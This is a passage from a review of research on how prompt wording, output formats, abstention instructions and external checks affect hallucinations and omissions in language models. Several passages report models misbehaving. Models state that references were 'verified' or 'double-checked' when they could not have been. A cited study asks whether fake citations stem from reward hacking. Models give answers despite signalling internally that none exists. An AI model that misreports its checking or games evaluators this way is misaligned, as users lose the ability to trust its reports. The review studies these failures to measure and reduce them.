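Distress is a different kind of emotional pressure. Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* by putting 2,075 mental health questions to Llama 3.3. They built each question from a description of the user, a topic, a situation and up to two emotional tones, such as hopeless or anxious. Human annotators found incorrect or fabricated clinical content in 6.5% of the replies. In 13.2%, the model left out important information, such as where to get help in a crisis.

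Replies to questions about crisis and suicide had a below-average rate of false content (4.3%), but 36.2% of them left out something important. A study that counted only fabrications would have rated this topic as relatively safe. Replies to questions about medication had the highest rate of false content, at 10.9%.

The abstract links failures to both context and tone, but the paper's analyses give conflicting results on tone. In a statistical model, several emotional tones predicted failures, especially omissions. The researchers then paired questions that led to failures with similar questions that didn't, matching everything except tone, and found no significant difference in tone between the two groups. That comparison could easily have missed a modest effect, because it used a limited number of pairs and each tone appeared in only a minority of questions.

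In the matched comparison of 76 pairs, the questions that led to false content described the situation at greater length (21.9 words on average, compared with 17.1) and in more complex language. This doesn't necessarily count against adding detail, because longer questions aren't always clearer. In a separate analysis, GPT-4o compared failed questions with very similar successful ones and gave the failed ones high scores for ambiguity and for missing clinical details. For example, "How long does depression last?" leaves unclear whether the user means a single episode, and a long account of someone's situation can leave out the same information.

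### Short answers

Users and operators often ask for short answers because they cost less and are quicker to read. Le Jeune and colleagues tested the effect of such requests with questions based on satirical news and misleading forum posts. Some questions treated an invented event as real, while others were sensible questions that the source had answered with a joke. About half of the 876 prompts had neutral instructions or none, and the rest had an instruction to answer concisely, briefly or in a few words.

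One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the far-right Rassemblement National won the elections. A correct answer has to reject the premise, which an instruction to be brief may discourage. The researchers suggest that a brief answer leaves too little room to explain why the premise is false. This seems likely for complicated misconceptions, but "No country has announced this" is hardly longer than a false answer. The instruction may also discourage rejecting the premise by implying that a simple answer exists and that the user expects one.

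Eleven of the 17 models did significantly worse when told to be brief, by up to 20%. Comparing these models with the ones that were sensitive to confident users shows that the two kinds of pressure affect different models:

| Significantly worse with | Models |
|---|---|
| Both confident users and short answers | DeepSeek V3 (March 2025 version), Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Grok 2, Mistral Large, Mistral Small 3.1 |
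| Confident users only | DeepSeek V3 (original version), Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 Max |
| Short answers only | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick |
| Neither | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B |

A developer who trains a model to stand up to confident users can't assume that it will also handle demands for short answers. However, a model that showed no statistically significant difference may still have a small one, and a few of these results were close to the significance threshold. The researchers also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and expect them to fail in different ways.

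The significance tests for brevity cover only the satirical questions, so they don't show that a short answer to an ordinary factual question is more likely to be wrong. They also count each reply once, however many false details it contains. In the researchers' example of a false answer to the question about France, a model names Italy, attributes the story to *Le Monde*, and describes a secret agreement between the French president and the Italian prime minister. An instruction to answer in a few words might have produced only "Italy", which is also wrong but has fewer invented details.

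### Required fields

Software often passes a model's answer to another program, so developers ask for named fields instead of ordinary text. The most common format is JSON. If the model has no information for a required field, it can invent a value, break the format, or use an "unknown" option if the developer has provided one.

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested this by keeping the question the same and changing only the form of the answer. In one set of tests, a model saw a social media post with the number of likes and replies but none of the replies' text, and had to describe how people had reacted. It answered in free text, in a form that offered "insufficient evidence" or an empty value for each field, or in a form whose required fields had no such option. The table shows how often six of the 13 models invented a reaction:

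| Model | Free text | Form with a way out | Form without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 could detect that the information was missing, since its free-text answers nearly always noted this. With the strict form, however, it reported mixed opinions and listed themes from replies it had never received. Haiku invented reactions in more than half of its free-text answers, but it rejected the strict form all 40 times and explained why it couldn't fill it in. For Haiku, the most rigid format eliminated fabrication, although a program expecting JSON would have failed on every reply.

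For the nine open-weight models, the format explains much less. They already invented reactions in 65% to 100% of their free-text answers, so the strict form could add little. The comparison also used two scoring methods, with a language model judging the free text and software checking the forms.

The 100% rates also need careful interpretation. If a field accepts only a fixed list of sentiments and the list has no "unknown", every valid entry counts as a fabrication. A model can avoid fabricating only by breaking the format, so the developer who wrote the form is partly responsible.

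A second test, with customer support tickets, shows this more clearly. The tickets gave details such as their priority but included no transcript of the customer's call. GPT-5.5 made up the customer's mood in all 20 tickets, usually from clues such as a high priority, because it had to choose from a fixed list. It never invented a quotation, since that field accepted any text and the model could write that none was available. Usman argues that requiring a minimum number of entries leaves no room for a disclaimer, but the complaints field had such a minimum and GPT-5.5 invented complaints in only 3 of the 20 tickets. A minimum can still lead a model to invent entries, as it does when a user demands twenty references.

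The three Claude models invented nothing about these customers in any format, so Sonnet's 90% rate for social media posts doesn't apply to support tickets. When the tickets did include a transcript, all four commercial models filled in every required field correctly, so they weren't just refusing to use the form.

Adding an "insufficient evidence" option is an obvious fix. It worked well for GPT-5.5, but the smaller open models mostly ignored it. In a further test, software restricted five of them to output that fitted the form, which still included the option. In 200 attempts, none of the five used it for the sentiment, the themes or the sample reaction, where it would have prevented a fabrication. Two of them used it a total of 12 times for how controversial the post was, so those two could produce the phrase.

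A standing instruction not to infer sentiment also failed with the strict form for four of the six models Usman tested, including GPT-5.5, but it completely stopped one small model, Phi-4, from inventing reactions. Usman ran this test only ten times per model, compared with 40 attempts per model and format in the main tests, or slightly more for Opus. The large differences for GPT-5.5 are very unlikely to be chance, but the results come from one researcher and two kinds of form.

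Models can also make up values when they call a tool that requires them, such as a restaurant search. When Le Jeune and colleagues removed necessary details from users' requests, models tended to invent the missing values instead of holding back the call. Removing details reduced accuracy more than adding irrelevant ones or requiring the model to convert a value. Conversions can fail too. In one example, the user wants restaurants near Kumbo, a town in Cameroon, but the tool accepts only coordinates. The answer gives coordinates about 260 kilometres from the town, and the search would run normally with them.

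Forms can also contain many errors when the information is available. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) reports that even models that followed the required format more than 97% of the time got 17% to 31% of the values wrong. Many of these errors are probably ordinary mistakes rather than fabrications, but a program that checks only the format would accept both.

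## Instructions that tell the model not to make things up

A prompt can also ask for restraint. Users and operators often add one of these instructions:

| Instruction | Typical wording | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to abstain | "If you don't know, say so." | Replace guesses with "I don't know" |
| Confidence threshold | "Answer only if you are more than 75% sure." | Set how cautious the model should be |
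| Expert persona | "You are an expert librarian." | Draw on specialist knowledge and habits |
| Ban on invention | "Do not invent sources." | Limit references to real ones |
| Request for support | "Quote the source of each claim." | Tie each claim to an existing text |
| Self-check | "Check your draft and correct it." | Catch errors before the user sees them |

The value of telling a model not to make things up depends on how many wrong answers this prevents, how many right answers the user loses, and whether the model gets better at choosing which questions to answer or just answers fewer.

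### Permission to say "I don't know"

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured all of this for GPT-4o. They wrote four possible answers for each of 1,000 factual questions from SimpleQA. In the first run, the model had to pick one of the four. In the second, it could also abstain by picking a fifth option, and the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer and that "It's better to be safe than sorry". The last row of the table is a calculation for comparison.

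| Per 1,000 questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o has to answer | 637 | 363 | 0 |
| GPT-4o may abstain | 300 | 134 | 566 |
| Skipping 566 questions at random | 276 | 158 | 566 |

When GPT-4o was allowed to abstain, it gave 229 fewer wrong answers but also 337 fewer right ones. This is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about one and a half times as much harm as a right one does good. GPT-4o was also barely better than chance at choosing which questions to skip. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%, so most of the drop in wrong answers came from answering fewer questions.

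The prompt's warning was false, because every question had a correct answer among the four options. The result therefore shows the effect of a strong push towards caution, and a milder instruction such as "say so if you don't know" might lose fewer right answers.

The same prompt had very different effects on other models. Kumaran and colleagues analysed four models, whose abstention rates ranged from 27% to 82%, and left out a fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained only 4% of the time. An operator who switches models can't assume that an instruction will have the same effect on the new one.

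The cautionary prompt that Omar and colleagues used with patient cases looked more successful, but every case contained an invented detail, so they couldn't test whether the prompt caused unnecessary caution.

### When the model has a usable signal

An instruction to be careful contains no facts about the subject, so it can help only if something in the model's processing already differs between questions it can answer and questions it can't. For example, when the model can't answer a question, it may give every candidate answer a low probability, or a name in the question may be unfamiliar to it.

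Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a signal of this kind controls abstention in Gemma 3 27B:

1. They recorded the model's internal activity just before it answered. In some cases it strongly favoured an answer over abstaining, and in others it only slightly did.
2. They subtracted the average activity in the second group from the average in the first, which gave a pattern associated with confidence.
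3. They added this pattern to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model worked on 500 new questions.

Gemma abstained on 66.5% of the questions when pushed hardest towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when pushed hardest towards high confidence. The questions and the prompt stayed the same, which is good evidence that confidence helps determine whether Gemma abstains. But confidence was only a rough guide to whether its answers were right, since their accuracy hardly differed, at 59.2% with the low-confidence push and 53.7% with the high-confidence one.

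In the first run, GPT-4o assigned a higher probability to a random right answer than to a random wrong one about 90% of the time, so skipping its least probable answers would probably have worked much better than letting the model choose which to skip. The size of this gap is uncertain, though, because the paper gives two quite different values of the same measure for Gemma (81% and 62%).

Telling a model to "abstain if you are unsure" doesn't help when it is certain of a wrong answer. Simhi and colleagues found that some methods for reducing hallucinations worked well on average but disproportionately badly on errors that models made with high certainty despite having the right answer. Invented references may cause a similar problem. A familiar author, a typical title and a real journal can each be a probable continuation, and the model may have no signal that the combination doesn't exist.

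According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models can detect internally that a problem has no solution and still give one. In such cases, the model at least has an internal signal that an instruction not to make things up could draw on.

### Questions that nobody could answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) examined abstention on a much larger scale, with 20 models and 20 datasets. The questions that call for abstention include those with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. In one example, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 milligrams per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight. Asking for the weight counts as abstaining, as does pointing out a false assumption or answering with adequate caveats.

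The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models from which developers had trained them:

| Model | Right on answerable questions | Abstained when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, trained from Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1, trained from Qwen 2.5 32B | 80% | 43% |

Reasoning training made the models slightly more accurate but reduced appropriate abstention by 24 percentage points on average. Allowing more reasoning generally raised accuracy further without improving or worsening abstention. The reasoning text often contained doubts that the final answer left out. On some maths problems, s1.1 made up the missing information and then solved the problem. Changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 had mixed effects.

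Kirichenko and colleagues then tried a long system prompt instructing the models to reply "I don't know" rather than guess when the evidence was insufficient, and to ask for clarification when a question was nonsensical, underspecified or based on a false assumption. Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often when they should have, and the share of abstentions that were appropriate didn't fall significantly. The researchers consider the prompt useful in practice but doubt that it fixes the models' underlying difficulty in reasoning about uncertainty.

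This result is more encouraging than GPT-4o's, but the two tests involve different kinds of missing information. The dog's weight is missing from the question itself, so a model can notice the gap by reading carefully. A request for five papers on Icelandic boarding schools doesn't indicate which papers the model failed to learn. The system prompt results also cover only abstention, so they don't show whether the models' answers to the remaining questions stayed correct.

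The prompt combined many instructions, including a knowledge cutoff date and a statement that the model had no internet access, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. The models tested are from 2024 and early 2025. The language model that judged the replies agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

### Stated confidence thresholds

An instruction that begins "If you don't know" doesn't specify how confident the model must be to answer. Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the required confidence and a matching penalty for errors. A model that followed such instructions exactly could be held to a higher confidence threshold for a question about a drug dose than for a pub quiz question.

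Kumaran and colleagues tested confidence thresholds from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They instructed the model to silently estimate how likely its answer was to be right, and to give the answer only if the estimate was above the threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it didn't apply the threshold accurately. When its measured confidence was 80%, it abstained about half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. Raising the threshold by 10 points made its answers only about 1.1 points more accurate. A model that judged its confidence well and followed a 90% threshold would get at least 90% of its answers right.

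With the same prompt, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only about a third above that. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases. At a threshold of 100%, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions with 13 of them, and on every question with the best one, which the researchers used in their main experiment. A user who writes only one version could easily end up with one that has little effect on Gemma.

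A prompt can also express a threshold through points. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tests open models with several such rules, and *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) includes a much harsher one. In each case, a right answer earns one point:

| Rule in the prompt | Confidence above which answering pays |
|---|---|
| "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, a wrong answer earns 0 | 75% |
| "I don't know" earns 0, a wrong answer loses 3 points | 75% |
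| "I don't know" earns 0, a wrong answer loses 4 points | 80% |
| "I don't know" earns 0, a wrong answer loses 100 points | 99% |

The first two rules call for identical behaviour, so a model that abstains much more under one of them is reacting to the wording rather than the threshold. A general rise in abstention therefore doesn't show that a model is following the threshold.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering as the stated penalty for wrong answers rose. Their average scores fell below zero, particularly on two sets of very hard questions. The researchers then added a sentence telling the models to use their stated confidence to decide whether to answer or abstain. This barely changed how often the models abstained or how confident they said they were, so wrong answers didn't fall.

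A clearer instruction may explain GPT-4o's partial success. Kumaran and colleagues told the model the cut-off and gave it a numbered option for abstaining, whereas a penalty leaves the model to work out the cut-off itself. The two experiments differ in other ways, so this explanation is uncertain.

Training doesn't automatically solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier method that put varying confidence targets in the training prompts and penalised errors according to the target. The resulting model hallucinated at largely the same rate whatever the target in the prompt.

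### Expert personas

A persona prompt gives the model a role, such as "You are an expert in mathematics", in the hope that it will draw on text by experts and copy their care. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found in *Principled Personas* that expert personas usually improved performance or made no significant difference, but that irrelevant details about the persona lowered performance by up to almost 30 percentage points. Their methods for making models less sensitive to such details worked only for the largest and most capable models.

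*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports worse results. Every version of the expert persona lowered the six models' accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, and the shortest version lowered it least. In a separate test of written answers, long personas raised scores for extracting information and for science, but lowered them for coding, mathematics and the humanities. The paper suggests that the persona may shift the model towards following instructions at the expense of recalling facts.

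The two results probably differ because they come from different models, tasks and personas. Neither supports using a persona to prevent fabrication. The lower accuracy on MMLU can't be explained by greater caution, because a model that misses the right answer on a multiple-choice test normally picks a wrong one rather than declining to answer.

Personas may also make errors harder to spot. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared four ways of prompting on 1,140 questions, using 38 expert roles. Overall differences in quality were small. Answers with a persona seemed more expert and had more structure and a more professional tone, but they were less direct and harder to read. Personas did best when the user wanted advice in medicine or psychology. People asking for medical advice may well value that style, but a professional tone doesn't make a citation more trustworthy.

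### "Do not invent sources"

There is little direct evidence that telling a model not to invent sources works. Adıgüzel and Çeler combined this instruction with a librarian persona in their strictest prompt, and found no significant improvement in a small experiment. Naser told models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also demanded at least eight, and many of the references still failed his checks. Both prompts included other instructions, so the results don't show the effect of this one alone.

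*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) examines one possible reason why telling a model not to invent citations might not be enough. An evaluator who doesn't look up references can't tell a real citation from an invented one, so training that rewards answers that look well supported may reward both equally. A model trained this way would have learned to fabricate, and a one-sentence instruction would have to counteract that training. To separate this explanation from simple ignorance, the study includes questions about obscure but real work and questions with no correct citation. A model that fabricates only because it can't recall a source should behave similarly on both, since it can't supply a correct citation for either.

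Recent models still fabricate references. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), the five models from 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their responses and got every checked field right in 31.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found real papers as often as Claude Opus 4.6, but named the correct authors less than half as often.

### Naming or quoting the source

A user can instead ask the model to give a source for each claim. In 2023, researchers proposed adding phrases such as "According to Wikipedia" to prompts, hoping that models would stay closer to text they had learned from that source. Evidence of how well this works on current models is hard to find. The phrase doesn't give the model access to Wikipedia, so an answer that begins "According to Wikipedia" may still differ from the article.

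A request for exact quotations is stricter, and it lets readers compare the quotations with the original. If the user pasted the document into the prompt, they can search it for the quoted words in seconds. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of hallucination in longer conversations, requires verbatim quotations from sources as a more direct way to assess whether answers are grounded in training data.

Asking for a quotation without supplying a document still demands precise output, and the model may invent the quotation as well. The text of *Varghese* attributed words to real court decisions that didn't contain them. The reader can therefore check a quotation the model gives from memory, but it isn't evidence by itself.

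### Checking and revising a draft

The simplest self-check is a sentence such as "Check your answer for errors and correct it". A more elaborate version, Chain-of-Verification, dates from 2023. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025) and *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describe the procedure:

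1. The model drafts an answer, for example that a trial found 34 minutes of extra sleep after a school moved its first lesson.
2. It writes questions that would test the facts in the draft, such as "How much longer did the pupils sleep?"
3. It answers each of these questions separately.
4. It compares the new answers with the draft and rewrites whatever doesn't match.

The separate answers in the third step can expose a guess that changes between attempts, but not an error the model repeats every time, as happens with many invented package names. The 2026 paper warns that, without outside data, the method may confirm wrong answers, especially in specialised fields that need detailed, current information.

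The best figures for newer models come from the consistency check by Kalai and colleagues, in which a model abstained if its two independent answers disagreed. With this check, GPT-5 lost about one right answer for every four wrong ones it avoided. That ratio is much better than GPT-4o's when it had permission to abstain, although the models and question formats differ. But a user who types "double-check this" in the same conversation doesn't get an independent second answer.

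*Do I Really Know?* (2026) trained small models to check their own facts, using examples of several checking strategies. Combining strategies helped, but using more than four added little. The models scored lower on recall and on F1, a measure that combines recall with precision, when they relied on changes made only at answer time instead of learned checking. Some of the skill of checking therefore seems to come from training, and a prompt can't supply it.

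### When a model says it has checked

A user may ask for five references, add "verify each one before you reply", and receive a list that ends with "All references have been verified". A model without tools can't have opened a DOI or searched a library catalogue. That last sentence is a likely ending for a reply to that request, whether or not the papers exist, much like ChatGPT's claim of "double-checking" in *Mata*.

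A model without tools can still do some checking, such as recalling a reference a second time or noticing that a supposed author died before the publication date. Such checks may catch real errors, and three of the four models that Spracklen and colleagues tested could recognise most of the package names they had invented. But these checks only compare the model's outputs with each other, not with an outside source, so labelling a reference "verified" overstates what the model could have checked.

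A search tool leaves evidence outside the model's own account. The user can see which search the software ran, which page it opened and whether the page shows the same title and authors. The model's statement that it verified a reference adds nothing to this record. If a chatbot says it has verified five references but the record shows only three pages, it has not checked the other two.

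## Search, automatic checks and newer models compared with better wording

An instruction such as "use only real packages" changes which replies are likely, but it can't stop the model from inventing a name. Its effect also varies with the model and the phrasing. Gemma 3 27B, for example, followed some paraphrases of a confidence threshold far better than others. Users can also correct only the gaps they notice, and a programmer who asks how to use dotenv-vault-lite presumably thinks it exists.

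Other remedies don't depend on the user finding the right words, but each has its own blind spot:

| Remedy | What it can catch or prevent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a DOI | A DOI that leads nowhere or to another article | A real article that doesn't support the claim |
| Looking up a package | A name that nobody has registered | A malicious package under a registered name |
| Static analysis of code | A function that a real package lacks | Errors that depend on the data the program receives |
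| Retrieval | Guesses about facts in the retrieved documents | Mistakes in choosing or reading those documents |
| Training to abstain | Guesses the model recognises as guesses | Wrong answers it is sure of |

### Looking up references

A working DOI is weak evidence that a reference is real, because most of the DOIs on GPT-4o's invented references led to real articles on other subjects. Someone has to check that the linked article matches the reference.

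Searching for the title alone does not catch references that join a real title to false details. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of citations in computing education research, found 17 such references, all with at least some invented author names.

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) describes a large audit in *The Lancet* that combined the two checks. Topaz and colleagues looked up about 97 million references by DOI or PubMed number, and counted a reference as fabricated only if the record didn't match and they couldn't find the title in the major databases. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in early 2026.

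Several free programs now automate these checks. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33, such as a wrong title, author or DOI.

| Program | Problem references flagged (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Problem references among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 1 of 36 |
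| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 2 of 39 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 4 of 47 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 9 of 27 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 15 of 66 |

Only one of the 36 references that RefChecker accepted had a problem, so its approval was informative. Its warnings were much less informative, because more than half were about sound references. HalRef flagged sound references about as often as faulty ones, so its verdicts were useless here, perhaps partly because it is designed for papers in one particular conference format.

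False alarms happen when a program misreads the reference list in a PDF or when its databases lack a real publication. Each one takes an author a few minutes to resolve, but an editor who rejected papers on such a warning alone would treat many authors unfairly. The test is also small, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from a single document.

### Looking up packages

A registry lookup shows reliably whether a package name exists today. Slopsquatting defeats it, because the invented name then exists.

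In *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026) therefore also examined each package's age, number of releases, author and description. They gave 289 prompts to six models, which produced 1,734 Python programs. On 189 ordinary tasks, the models invented almost no packages after the researchers accounted for import names that differ from package names. In Churilov's study, 2.2–3.4% of responses contained an invented package. Hillah and colleagues probably found fewer because their tasks mostly involve well-known libraries.

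The other 100 prompts asked for obscure or invented libraries. On these, the extra signals flagged ten programs that a plain lookup would have passed, all because of two registered packages, pyzenith and chartcraft. The researchers didn't judge either package malicious. They assigned these warnings a probability of about 30%, which they say comes from engineering judgement rather than measurement. Because they labelled every registered package as real, the experiment can't show how often such a warning is justified.

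Raj and Sahu also recommend a second check, because a plain lookup passes suspicious packages that somebody has already registered.

Databases of known malware fill part of this gap, but they list only packages that somebody has already reported. Hillah and colleagues searched one and found no entry for pyzenith or chartcraft. A genuine package can also automatically install another that an attacker has compromised, and checking the first package's name won't reveal this.

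### Static analysis

A registry lookup can confirm that NumPy exists, but it can't detect a call to an invented NumPy function such as trimmed_mean. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can detect the call if the tool has a description of NumPy's functions.

Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested two common Python tools, Mypy and Pyright, and a grammar of valid calls that they built from the libraries' documentation. They report that static tools detected 16–70% of all errors and 14–85% of invented library features, depending on the model and the tasks.

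A tool can flag a faulty program for the wrong reason, for instance by complaining about a harmless line. The researchers therefore examined 200 hallucinations from each of three benchmarks by hand:

| Benchmark | Flagged by Mypy or Pyright | Flagged for the right reason | Static analysis could plausibly catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
| ODEX | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
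| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

The last column is the researchers' estimate of the upper limit. Better tools could approach it by tracking how a program changes its data, but some errors depend on data the tool cannot access, such as a column that mixes text and numbers.

Better wording would have prevented some of the others. Ambiguous requests caused 36.9% of the sampled hallucinations in ODEX and 34.1% in BigCodeBench, but only 1.1% in DS-1000. In BigCodeBench, for example, the word "dataset" led models to write code for a table when the test used an array. Both data types exist, so the models misunderstood the request rather than fabricating something. Prompt length can't be the main explanation for the difference between benchmarks, though the researchers connect the two because DS-1000 has the longest prompts. BigCodeBench's prompts average 663 characters and ODEX's only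 88, yet they have similar shares of hallucinations caused by ambiguous requests.

Finding an error didn't mean a model could fix it. The researchers asked o3-mini to repair the failing programs. When it had Pyright's report, the share of GPT-4's DS-1000 programs that ran rose from 76.8% to 82.1%, but the share with the right answer rose only from 47.7% to 48.7%. Without any report, o3-mini did slightly better on both.

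They also used the grammar to block invalid calls while a model was writing. This reduced invented features for all three models on ODEX, by at most 1.6 percentage points, and had mixed results elsewhere. In one example, the grammar kept a model from using an option called use_line_collection in a chart. The new code used only valid options but still didn't draw the horizontal chart that the user wanted. (The charting library, Matplotlib, had this option in earlier versions, so the original error was outdated information rather than a fabrication.)

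### Retrieval and other defences against invented packages

The checks above examine an answer after the model has written it. Retrieval gives the model real names before it answers. Djire and colleagues, in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, compared it with six other defences:

- Retrieval adds five entries from the package registry to the prompt.
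- Self-Refine has the model criticise and revise its own list up to five times.
- Greedy decoding always selects the most probable token.
- Contrastive decoding favours tokens that a stronger model rates much higher than a weaker one does.
- DoLa makes a similar comparison between the late and early layers of a single model.
- ALCD applies DoLa's comparison only at selected tokens.
- Nudging lets a second model supply tokens where the first is unsure.

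The researchers took the 1,000 most popular packages for each of four programming languages and had GPT-4o-mini turn each package's description into a request. Eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters then recommended packages. The researchers checked the names against registry lists from March 2026 and repeated each test three times.

In a second set of 4,000 requests, the user told the model to install and use a package that doesn't exist. The table gives the invented share of package names, averaged over the eight models from the published results:

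| Language | Ordinary request, no defence | With retrieval | With Self-Refine | False name in request, no defence | With retrieval | With Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 22% | 11% | 19% | 73% | 38% | 53% |
| JavaScript | 23% | 36% | 18% | 76% | 58% | 57% |
| Ruby | 35% | 12% | 32% | 86% | 78% | 75% |
| Rust | 38% | 13% | 33% | 57% | 63% | 54% |

For ordinary requests, retrieval lowered the overall average from 29.7% to 18.1%, the best result of any defence. According to the abstract, it helped in 18 of the 32 combinations of model and language, but the detailed results show a lower rate in 24, and the lowest rate of any method in 19. Retrieval made seven of the eight models worse in JavaScript. The researchers suspect the npm index or the way they searched it, but didn't establish the cause.

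This test probably overstates how well retrieval would work for real users. Each request came from a registry description, and the retrieval system searched the same registry, so a close match was usually available. A real user's request may look nothing like the description of the package they need.

False names raised the rates sharply. The abstract reports increases of up to 45 percentage points, but the detailed results include larger ones. Gemma 4B's rate rose by an average of 58 points across the four languages, and by 74 points in JavaScript, from 14.6% to 88.6%. The two sets of requests were also for different things, so the false names may not explain the whole increase.

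Retrieval or Self-Refine had the lowest fabrication rate in 29 of the 32 combinations when the request contained a false name. The decoding methods can't check whether a package exists, and they may make a name more likely when the prompt has already made it probable. Retrieval tended to work better for weaker models, and Self-Refine for models better able to correct themselves.

A lower rate doesn't always mean fewer invented packages. When Python requests contained false names, retrieval cut the share of DeepSeek 6.7B's suggested packages that were invented from 73% to 41%. But the model suggested almost five times as many packages, so the number of invented names rose from 423 to 1,156, and a programmer who tried every suggestion would be worse off.

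The opposite problem is a model that recommends nothing and so invents nothing. Djire and colleagues therefore also scored usefulness. For each request, they made a reference set from the original package and the packages with the most similar descriptions. Precision is the share of the model's suggestions that belong to this set, and recall is the share of the set that the model suggested. The score combines them:

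usefulness = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the set contains five packages and a model suggests four, two of which are in the set. Precision is 50%, recall is 40%, and the score is 44%. An empty list scores zero.

Greedy decoding had the highest usefulness score with every version of the reference set, and it lowered the average share of invented packages from 29.7% to 25.6%. The researchers consider it the best compromise, though they don't make this comparison for retrieval. The score depends heavily on the size of the reference set. When the set grew from one package to ten, average recall fell from 23.4% to 2.7%, partly because a model that suggests three packages can't cover ten. Similar descriptions are only a rough sign that two packages do the same job.

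The researchers also left retrieval out of a follow-up in which the models wrote complete programs. In that test, Self-Refine increased the number of invented packages, and some decoding methods broke the code. With nudging, for example, 29% of DeepSeek 6.7B's Rust programs had syntax errors.

They also measured the effect of a counting mistake. Modules such as json come with Python and have no entry on PyPI, so a simple lookup there would count them as invented. Depending on the defence, this would have raised the Python rates by 2.8 to 9.4 percentage points. It would also have made retrieval look more effective, with a drop of 18 points instead of 13, because models with retrieval named fewer of these modules. Churilov checked his earlier results for this mistake and found no standard modules among the names he had counted as invented.

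### What newer models achieve with and without search

Web search also reduces errors in ordinary answers but doesn't eliminate them. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 with and without browsing and reported the results in the model's system card. According to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), 5.8% of responses contained incorrect information with browsing and 10.9% without it. Aigazine explains that the 5.8% is the share of responses in which an AI model with web access found at least one major error, and that the prompts imitated real ChatGPT conversations. Measured by individual claim, the error rate was 0.8%, about a seventh as high.

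A newer model isn't necessarily more accurate. In the same comparison, GPT-5.1 made major errors in 8.8% of responses, more than GPT-5's 7.3%. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant makes 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about medicine, law and finance. That figure comes from OpenAI's own test and is relative, so it doesn't show how many errors remain.

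Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview reports wrong answers and abstentions separately. On a multilingual test of factual knowledge, the model answered "unsure" 55.2% of the time and was wrong 12.1% of the time, according to the digest *Honesty & Hallucinations*. In another test, it rejected false premises in 80.0% of cases, compared with 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

An independent benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), rewards this kind of caution. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and scores run from −100 to 100. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts one, and an abstention counts as zero. In the original test, Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. On Artificial Analysis' current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The two versions may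 not be fully comparable, but the improvement is large.

Claude Fable 5.1 also has the highest accuracy, at 68%. If the index still subtracts wrong answers from right ones, the model answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly and abstained on about 10%, giving it a selective risk of about 24%.

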